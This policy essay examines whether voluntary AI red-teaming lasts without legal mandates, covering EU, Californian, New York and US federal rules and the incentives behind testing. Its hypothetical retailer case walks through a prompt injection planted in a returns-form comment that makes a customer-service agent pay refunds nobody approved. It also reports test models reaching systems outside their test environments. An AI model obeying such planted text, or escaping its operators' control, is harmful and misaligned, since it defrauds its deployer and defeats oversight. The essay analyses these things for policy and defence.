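# Whether voluntary AI red-teaming lasts without a legal mandate, and what keeps organisations paying for it

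## What a red-teaming programme is and where the law requires one

Red-teaming, or adversarial testing, is the practice of deliberately attacking or misusing one's own system, or having others do so, to find failures before they cause harm. The term comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". Computer-security specialists borrowed it for exercises in which skilled intruders try to get into an organisation's network. A penetration test is narrower: an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) compared red-teaming in computer security and AI, drawing on a workshop of academics, officials and companies. It describes the security version as relatively mature, but says the AI version still has no agreed best practice. Some people use the term for attempts to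 break a model's safeguards, and others use it for almost any measurement of what a model can do.

Several of the largest AI developers promised the White House in 2023 that they would red-team their models before release, and some companies that only use AI now do the same with the products they build on it. Much of this testing began without a legal requirement. Some people expect companies to continue it out of self-interest, some expect it to decline without a legal duty, and others expect customers, insurers and public opinion to sustain it. Judging between these views requires a definition of "lasting" and an account of where the law already requires testing, since a programme that exists under threat of a fine provides little evidence about voluntary ones.

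### A shop tests its customer-service agent

Suppose a retailer wants to put an AI agent on its website to answer questions, look up orders and pay refunds of up to $200. The agent runs on a language model rented from a developer such as OpenAI or Google. Three weeks before launch, the retailer asks five people to attack the agent: two of its own security engineers, a call-centre supervisor who knows what dishonest customers try, and two testers from an outside firm.

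The testers start with obvious attacks, such as asking for another customer's address while posing as her husband. They argue, over forty or fifty messages, that the shop owes them a discount that does not exist. They try to get the agent to make racist jokes in a chat window that carries the shop's logo. Then they try attacks through the text the agent reads as it works. One tester fills in a returns form and writes in the comment box, as if addressing the agent, that a supervisor has already approved the refund and the goods need not come back. Security people call this prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material that the model should treat only as information.

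The agent pays. The tester tries the trick twenty times with slightly different wording, and it works six times. The write-up of this finding gives the exact text, the number of tries and successes, what an attacker would gain, how easily a stranger could copy the trick, and a suggested fix. The counts matter because a language model can respond differently to the same words each time, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of how often the trick will work.

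Some repairs cost much more than others. The engineers could add a line to the agent's instructions telling it to disregard comment boxes. This takes an hour, but a more cleverly worded comment may well get around it. They could send every refund without a return to a human clerk, which closes this hole but adds wage costs. They could also remove the agent's power to issue refunds until the next version. The red team recommends one of these repairs, but the manager responsible for the launch date usually decides, and sometimes a security chief or a committee can overrule that decision. The testers then attack again. In a standing programme, they also return whenever the developer updates the underlying model, because an update can reopen a hole that was closed in the old version.

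Red-teaming can show that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, which is why CSET treats a result as a snapshot under specific conditions and warns against reading it as a guarantee. The retailer's six refunds are firm evidence of a weakness, but the addresses that did not leak show only that five people failed to extract them in three weeks.

### Who tests, and what they look for

The retailer's own engineers can read the agent's code and will still be there for the next version, but they report to managers who want the launch. External testers, such as a paid contractor, a research group or a government institute, have less to lose from bad news, although a contractor would like the next contract. How much they can find depends on what the company lets them see. An external tester might be a contractor with two days and the public chat window, or a government laboratory with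 weeks of access to a version of the model without its safeguards. In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's June 2026 policy proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, counts developers' partnerships with the centre among the existing building blocks of a national safety regime.

The retailer is a deployer because it builds on a model that somebody else trained. The company that trained the model is the developer, or a frontier developer if the model is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A frontier developer's red team tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company, and whether it could escape its operators' control. The retailer's red team tests how the model handles refunds, and neither team can do the other's work. CSET observes that most exercises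 examine a model in isolation, while many of the failures that worry people arise from the other services it connects to. OpenAI or Google could have tested their model for a year without finding the trick with the returns form, because the form belonged to the retailer.

### What counts as survival

A red-teaming programme is a standing arrangement, with staff, a budget, a schedule and a route by which findings reach the people who decide. It is voluntary if no law, licence or regulator's order requires it, even where customers, insurers or a public pledge press for it. Such a programme survives, in the sense that matters here, if it keeps four things:

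- the time testers have with a system before its release
- the money for staff, contractors and computing
- the range of dangers they may look for
- the power to change a release, by delaying it, altering it or stopping it

An advisory red team with no veto still has power if its reports reach someone who can hold a launch and occasionally does.

Suppose the retailer's programme runs for two more years. Marketing now fixes launch dates before testing starts, which cuts testing from three weeks to two days. The outside firm's contract lapses, and one of the engineers moves to another project. The remaining tester gets a checklist of offensive language, the problem that embarrassed a competitor last spring, and nobody tests refunds. Reports go into a shared folder after launch. The programme now fails on all four counts, but nobody has abolished it, and the company still truthfully states on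 its website that a red team tests every release.

This sort of decline is hard to see from outside because companies rarely publish how they test, partly because the details would help attackers. It is also hard to see from inside. A weaker test finds fewer problems, and a manager who sees the number of findings fall from thirty to four may conclude that the product has become safer. Judging a programme by its budget requires knowing what the money pays for. A smaller budget does not necessarily mean less testing, because software can now generate attacks automatically. An unchanged budget can amount to a cut if the agent has meanwhile gained access to customers' bank details.

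### The European duty to test

As of December 2026, the European Union has a full mandate, meaning a legal duty to test that is backed by a penalty. California has a disclosure law, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it require testing? | Largest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, adversarial testing by name | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duty since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
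| California SB 53 | Chiefly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No: publish a framework, follow it, report on assessments | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies | No: close to California's scheme | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | A promise of controls and audits | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

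Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to evaluate its model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to find and reduce systemic risks. Systemic risk is the Act's term for dangers that come with the most powerful models and could spread widely, for instance to public health or public security. The provider must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. A company that skipped the adversarial testing would break the law even if it disclosed the omission.

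Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the law presumes such risk in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved. The Commission is reviewing that threshold. The same guidance describes the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025 but is still bound by Article 55, and providers that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Code's testing requirements go further than the article's, because signatories accept, with exceptions, evaluation by independent outsiders.

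Article 55 secures some of the four conditions of survival better than others. It specifies a range of dangers to test for, though a broad one. It sets no minimum number of days and no budget, so how much testing it requires depends on the term "state of the art". Power over a release comes from outside the company. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the powers that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, has had since 2 August 2026: to request documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines.

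The Council of the EU adopted a simplifying law, the AI Omnibus, on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The law delayed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, in areas such as hiring and credit, by 16 months. The duties for general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers stayed on schedule, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, which also gives the length of the delay.

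The AI Office has begun enforcement by requesting information from companies. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests on 1 September, covering safety, security and copyright. The two accounts may describe one round or two. By mid-October, Euronews was describing a run of incidents at AI laboratories as the rules' first test, in the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A request for documents can establish whether a company tested at all, but judging whether it tested well enough is harder, and the AI Office has had these powers for only four months.

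The duty has two gaps. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a model that a laboratory keeps for such work may fall outside Article 55 however capable it is. The retailer also falls outside, because the article applies to model providers, not to businesses that build a shop assistant on a model. Its main new duty since August is to tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

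The European dates also separate voluntary from legally required testing by the large American developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell much the same models in Europe as they do at home. Their testing between 2023 and August 2025 was strictly voluntary. Their later testing of those models falls under a legal duty, which has been enforceable by fines since August 2026.

### California and New York: disclosure about testing

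California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on public disclosure. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these larger developers must publish a safety framework that states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a test finds them. The framework must also describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk, including its use of third parties. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, gives the results and states the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

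The statute does not order companies to red-team. It requires a company to follow its own framework and forbids materially false statements about its compliance. If the framework promises to red-team every model for a month before release, the company must do so while that promise stands, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The company may change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company therefore still decides how much time, money and power over a release to give red-teaming, but the law lets the public see those decisions.

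The law deliberately covers only a narrow range of risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Refund fraud falls far short of this definition. California does go further than the EU in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unreleased ones.

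The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That came close to a duty to test, since a developer could hardly judge the risk without testing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. The amended law requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Like SB 53, it regulates what developers disclose about testing but leaves the testing itself to them.

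### The federal position in the United States

No federal statute requires an AI developer to red-team a model. The closest thing to a federal rule was President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". The order used a Cold War law on defence production to direct developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the government, but it did not specify how much testing they had to do. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the regulation that would have made the reporting routine.

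The US government returned to the subject in 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one week in June that brought a new executive order on AI innovation and security, OpenAI's blueprint, and a bipartisan House draft bill called the Great American AI Act. In August the White House met the leading companies, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not publishing the framework.

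The most visible commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI). Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. It followed months in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

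1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company repairs what they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that repairs happen.

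On paper, this gives findings a route to a decision, which the retailer's programme lost. It is less clear whether it counts as red-teaming, because an auditor can assess a control by reading its documentation and interviewing staff, without attacking anything. The four layers also set aside no time for testing before a release.

The accord also carries no penalty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. Trump, who called the commitments "morally binding", appealed to the companies' self-interest, saying he trusted them because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the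 pact only "a start", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted the White House adviser David Sacks as treating it as mission accomplished.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for the board committee is softer. The companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors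 to finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline without a completed audit.

A binding alternative failed in the Senate on the day the Accord was signed. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected. Under that procedure, one objection is enough to stop a bill. The bill would have given the government access to models 45 days before release, setting a federal minimum for testing time, which is what testing programmes lose least noticeably. By Mills's account, it would also have created a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

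Cruz was meanwhile negotiating a separate safety bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that same morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that those talks had stalled too. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027.

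## The case that companies will keep testing because it pays them

Without a federal testing law, the United States relies on AI companies to attack their own models because they see a reason to. President Trump defended that arrangement on the day of the Accord, telling reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that oversight and transparency are "what these leaders are going to do" (Scribner and colleagues).

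These statements express confidence in the companies but give few reasons for it. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also said that their companies are at stake if something goes wrong. This is an economic argument, and the case for voluntary testing depends on it. On this argument, a company will keep paying testers as long as the failures they catch would cost it more than the testers' wages. How much testing it pays for therefore depends on how much of the damage it would have to pay for itself.

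Some politicians who block testing bills make a narrower claim. Senator Ted Cruz objected to Senator Mark Warner's bill because it would give too much authority to a safety board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". In mid-September Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have made companies build an emergency off-switch into their most powerful models. Paul warned that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. A person can accept both objections and still doubt that companies will test enough unaided. Cruz is negotiating a safety bill, and the Accord, which makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", leaves room for later laws. Few people in this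 debate hold that self-interest will be enough forever.

### Failures cost more after release

The refund trick against the retailer's agent worked in six of twenty attempts and could pay up to $200, so each attempt would earn an attacker up to $60 on average. If strangers shared the wording and tried it a thousand times over a weekend, the retailer could lose up to $60,000. It would then have to switch the agent off, separate the honest refunds from the fraudulent ones and answer angry customers, and its engineers would still need to make the repair they could have made before launch.

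Early testing saves money mainly by preventing damage, since the repair itself may cost about the same whether a fault is found early or late. *Are delayed issues harder to resolve?* (Menzies et al., 2016) examined 171 software projects and found no evidence for the common claim among software engineers that a fault becomes many times more expensive to fix the later it is found.

That damage can be larger for a developer than for a shop, because a flaw in a rented model reaches every business that builds on it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, also can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. It therefore has to find any serious weakness and act on it before release.

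### Attacks also expose unreliability

An agent that obeys instructions in a comment box will make mistakes with honest customers too. Someone who writes "your colleague said I could keep the shoes" may get a refund that nobody approved. If the engineers teach the agent to check such claims against the shop's records, they prevent fraud and also improve customer service. Red-teaming therefore does some of the work of quality assurance, which gives a manager who wants to launch the agent a reason to read the red team's report.

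Developers' own publications mix safety findings with commercial ones. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in September 2024 that companies had kept their promise to publish a model card, or transparency report, with each major new system (quoted in Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). These reports describe the testing and often cover hallucinations, which are confident false statements by language models. Hallucinations can harm people and drive away paying customers, so a company has two reasons to look for them.

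The overlap between safety and product quality is much smaller for the dangers that frontier developers test for. A model that gives accurate instructions to a would-be poisoner is working well if judged only as a product. Making it refuse doesn't make it more accurate, and if it also starts refusing legitimate chemists, the company loses some of their business. A developer can still have good commercial reasons to prevent such harm, but it can't count on the testing to improve the product as well.

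### Existing law already punishes some failures

A company that harms people with an untested AI system can be penalised under existing law. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, gives the example of a political consultant who used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The Federal Communications Commission applied a 1991 law on prerecorded calls, and the case led to a $6 million fine for the consultant and a $1 million fine for the telephone company that transmitted the calls. The case is good evidence that old laws reach new kinds of fraud, but weaker evidence that they make developers test, since neither fine fell on a developer.

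Ordinary law applies more directly to businesses that deploy AI. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but the retailer with the refund agent could expect a similar ruling if its agent misled a customer.

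Negligence law could give the large developers a stronger reason to test. Wildeford draws here on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, which describes three situations in which a developer might have to pay for harm:

- it develops a system carelessly, and the system creates a computer worm that spreads
- its system pursues a goal in a harmful way
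- it fails to take reasonable precautions against people who misuse its system

Courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, so voluntary testing can acquire some legal force without a statute. Once most developers red-team their models before release, an injured person's lawyer can more easily argue that a developer was careless if it stops testing, and this legal risk grows the longer the custom lasts.

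The customary level of testing can also fall. If every developer cut its testing from three weeks to two days, each could cite the others' practice in its defence. A court may still find a whole industry careless, as an American appeals court did in 1932 with tugboat owners who had not fitted radios, but such a case is harder to win. Negligence law also usually applies after somebody has suffered harm, and Wildeford concedes that enforcing existing law and containing the damage are separate problems.

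Consumer-protection law may also give companies a reason to keep testing. Miller reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital-rights group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that OpenAI had failed to put effective testing and risk management in place. The complaint is an allegation, not a ruling, so it shows only that critics think existing law might apply.

### Customers and investors

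Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial argument at the White House when he said that "safety is how trust is earned." A bank that rents a model for its call centre has its own regulators and reputation to consider, and it can switch developers after a serious failure. Buyers and insurers can also ask for evidence of testing before they sign a contract. Wildeford thinks markets generally handle safety well because companies that neglect it risk a public backlash, but he makes an exception for threats to national security.

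The evidence about investors is harder to interpret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. OpenAI may expect shareholders to punish a safety failure. Alternatively, Altman may have feared that shareholders would press for faster releases, since a company worried about safety would have less reason to delay listing if shareholders reliably rewarded caution. Many private investors welcome the government's hands-off policy. At an October event in San Francisco, founders and funders said it would bring higher profits to companies that build AI defence and security systems, according to Associated Press' *AI founders cheer as Trump calls for industry to self-police* (2026). Their enthusiasm was about sales, so it is weak evidence of whether they would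 pay for red teams.

### Companies can change their tests faster than a regulator

A developer's engineers know how they trained a model, which safeguards they added and which products will use it. They can rewrite a test as soon as somebody publishes a new attack. A regulator has to learn about the attack, draft a rule, consult on it and defend it in court. David Robinson, until recently a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". Robinson was arguing for binding law, but that pace also makes it hard to write a detailed testing rule that stays useful.

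Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of large projects, as a rule that went wrong. Full studies have sometimes taken more than four years and have delayed clean-energy projects that would have helped the environment. He fears that an early AI law could fail similarly, because the harms are poorly understood and the methods for preventing them are immature. A voluntary period lets companies learn which tests work before legislators make any compulsory. He argues that airlines adopted safety practices this way, through industry associations, and that those practices later became the basis of federal rules.

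Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina has suggested something similar for AI. He wants the industry to work out "self-imposed regs" that it finds acceptable, and perhaps a certification like the international standards for quality management. AI companies can already compare methods through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that holds regular meetings on safe development.

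The flexibility argument is strongest against a law that prescribes particular attacks, and weaker against one that only requires competent testing and leaves the method open, as Article 55 of the EU AI Act largely does. Wildeford himself treats pledges as a starting point and expects stronger measures to be necessary soon.

### Why companies say they started

Several developers had red teams before any law or government pledge called for them. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 to think like attackers and look for failures in AI systems. In a 2025 paper on lessons from attacking 100 of its own generative AI products, the company drew on the economics of computer security to argue that nobody can remove every weakness, but a defender can make an attack cost more than it is worth. Google's 2023 report on its AI red team presented the work as preparation for attacks on AI systems and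 as an extension of the red-teaming its security staff already did.

Anthropic gave research reasons for its red-teaming. When it published 38,961 attacks on its language models in August 2022, it said it wanted to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs, and hoped that openness would help developers agree on shared norms for testing. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, partly because judging some of the risks required specialist knowledge.

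The companies did all this without a legal order, which supports the claim that companies can find their own reasons to begin testing. However, the reasons they published mostly concern security and safety, and published reasons are an imperfect guide to what a company will keep funding in a bad year.

By July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the first set of White House commitments to red-team their systems. Sixteen months later all seven told Miller that they were testing new systems with both internal and external testers. OpenAI described a separate preparedness team that tested whether its models could help with cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. Anthropic said that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch and shared the results with its American counterpart. These were the companies' own accounts,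 and the companies did not say how long the testers had or whether a finding had ever delayed a release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was also saying that testing of powerful systems would need to become mandatory within about a year, so at least one company with a substantial programme did not expect voluntary testing to be enough.

### What should happen if the view is right

If testing pays for itself, companies should keep doing it after the politicians who encouraged it leave office. Trump's revocation of Biden's reporting order in January 2025 tested this. The following month, around the Paris summit, Google DeepMind updated its safety framework, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 released new ones. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reports that in September 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were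 still giving their models to government testers in the United States and Britain, though no law required it.

Both facts fit the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. Many of the companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks by the Paris meeting. Hersey interprets the sharing of models as part of an attempt to prevent strict American and British rules. That is a form of self-interest, but a company that tests to prevent legislation has less reason to continue once it is sure that none is coming.

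Spending on testing should also follow risk. When the retailer gives its agent new powers, its testing budget should rise unless cheaper methods can cover the extra testing. When it retires a feature, it can reasonably stop paying people to attack that feature. Outsiders can seldom check whether spending follows risk, because they would need to see both the budget and what it bought.

Finally, we should expect companies to sometimes hold back a product they could legally sell. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra appears to be such a case. Because the company gives up revenue, this is better evidence than a published framework, if the reason was the danger and not a commercial or technical problem.

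Defenders of voluntary testing make two arguments about companies that test very little. The first is that these companies pose less risk. A florist whose chatbot can only give opening hours doesn't need a red team, and a law requiring one would waste money. The second is that careless companies will lose customers to careful ones. This works only if customers can tell them apart, and a retailer that had cut its testing staff to one person could still truthfully advertise that it tested every release.

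The reply about lower risk needs an independent measure of risk. Otherwise, anyone could explain away a neglected programme by declaring the product safe. A rough measure would be what a system can do and how many people it can reach. By that measure, light testing at a developer with one of the world's most capable models would be strong evidence against the view that companies test because it pays, while light testing at the florist would be consistent with it.

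## The case that testing weakens unless the law requires it

A developer can believe that thorough testing is worthwhile and still cut it short because a rival is about to launch. For that reason, even some people who think well of the AI companies want a law. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) describes most of the leading laboratories as responsible and cooperative, but objects that they submit their models to government testers voluntarily and "can walk away at any time". Other supporters of a mandate trust the companies much less.

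### Campaigners, legislators and a state prosecutor

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. The signatories range from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), is mainly about trust. They write that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control, that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own safety commitments, and that voluntary transparency pledges "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The letter contains no figures on testing time or budgets, so it shows how widely people hold this view but not whether testing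 programmes have shrunk.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, signed the letter. It also publishes report cards on the companies, and for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers. One of the experts, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that "the capabilities race has become more extreme" and that companies had backed away from earlier commitments. The index recommends that OpenAI let outsiders enforce the danger thresholds in its safety framework, and that Google DeepMind submit to an independent audit.

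Senator Amy Klobuchar wants to require developers to work with government experts who would test their models. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) describes the bill that Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were discussing before their talks stalled. It would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test its products. President Trump said existing powers were adequate.

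Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is using some of those existing powers. In June 2026 the state sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they released ChatGPT despite safety warnings. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes Uthmeier's accusation that they had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of kids". In September he proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products help people commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that later that month he asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had more safety measures in place.

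If the Florida allegations are true, longer testing would not have solved the problem, because the release went ahead despite warnings. A duty to test would help in such a case only if it also gave someone the power to act on the results. The lawsuit also lends some support to Trump's position, since it relies on ordinary product-liability, negligence and consumer law.

### Companies that ask to be bound

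The heads of the three leading American developers have also called for binding rules. OpenAI has changed its position the most. *Required Evaluations*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, cites an OpenAI comment that voluntary commitments should suffice for matters such as testing before release. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that AI which speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and asked Congress for mandatory national regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that the company wanted the requirements to cover its competitors too.

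In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explains that Anthropic had previously backed only disclosure laws because the dangers were still poorly understood, the same reason Wildeford gives against early legislation. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for mandatory testing by outsiders. He also wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration.

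Anthropic's detailed proposal from that month (Anthropic, 2026) would protect some of what voluntary programmes can lose without anyone noticing. Developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under one enforcement option, a government agency could act if an independent evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly. Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue. To counter "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government could assign highly rated evaluators at random.

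In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes an industry-funded standards body that would review models for up to 30 days before release. Review would be voluntary at first, but once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint is weaker on this point because, as Khan observes, its evaluators could not block a release.

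These requests may also be self-interested. Large companies already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through certification, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports critics' fears that new rules would entrench them against start-ups. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and signed the coalition letter, accuses technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company's public support for a law is therefore weak evidence that it would welcome a strict one.

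Employees describe the same competitive pressure as their employers do. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If they are right, a company could sincerely want a law requiring more testing and still refuse to do that much testing without one.

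### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how this can happen. Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release competing models. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to give its red team the full six weeks or only one. The points in the table represent each company's profit minus the expected cost of failures its testers miss.

| | B tests fully | B shortens |
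|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 4, B gets 10 |
| **A shortens** | A gets 10, B gets 4 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If only one developer shortens its testing, it reaches customers five weeks before its rival, and the sales it gains are worth more to it than the extra failures cost. If both shorten their testing, neither gets a head start and both bear the cost of the extra failures.

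If B tests fully, A gets 8 points by testing fully and 10 by shortening its tests. If B shortens its tests, A gets 4 by testing fully and 5 by shortening. A does better by shortening in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore shorten their tests and get 5 each, although they would get 8 each if both tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither developer is reckless or mistaken about the value of testing. The points also leave out harm to anyone outside the two companies.

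Suppose a law punishes shortened testing. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Shortening gains a developer 2 points if its rival tests fully and 1 point if its rival shortens, so an expected penalty above 2 points makes full testing the better choice in both cases. Both developers then get 8 points and neither pays a fine, which is why a company might ask for a law that threatens it with penalties. If the expected penalty is between 1 and 2 points, a developer still gains by shortening when its rival tests fully, but not when its rival shortens, so probably only one of them would shorten.

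These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they help in judging whether a fine is large enough. If each point were worth €50 million, a developer that alone shortened its test would gain €100 million. California's largest fine, $1 million, would offset about 1% of that. Under the EU AI Act, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A greater than one-in-six chance of paying the full amount would be enough to deter it, provided the regulator could show that a one-week test was too short.

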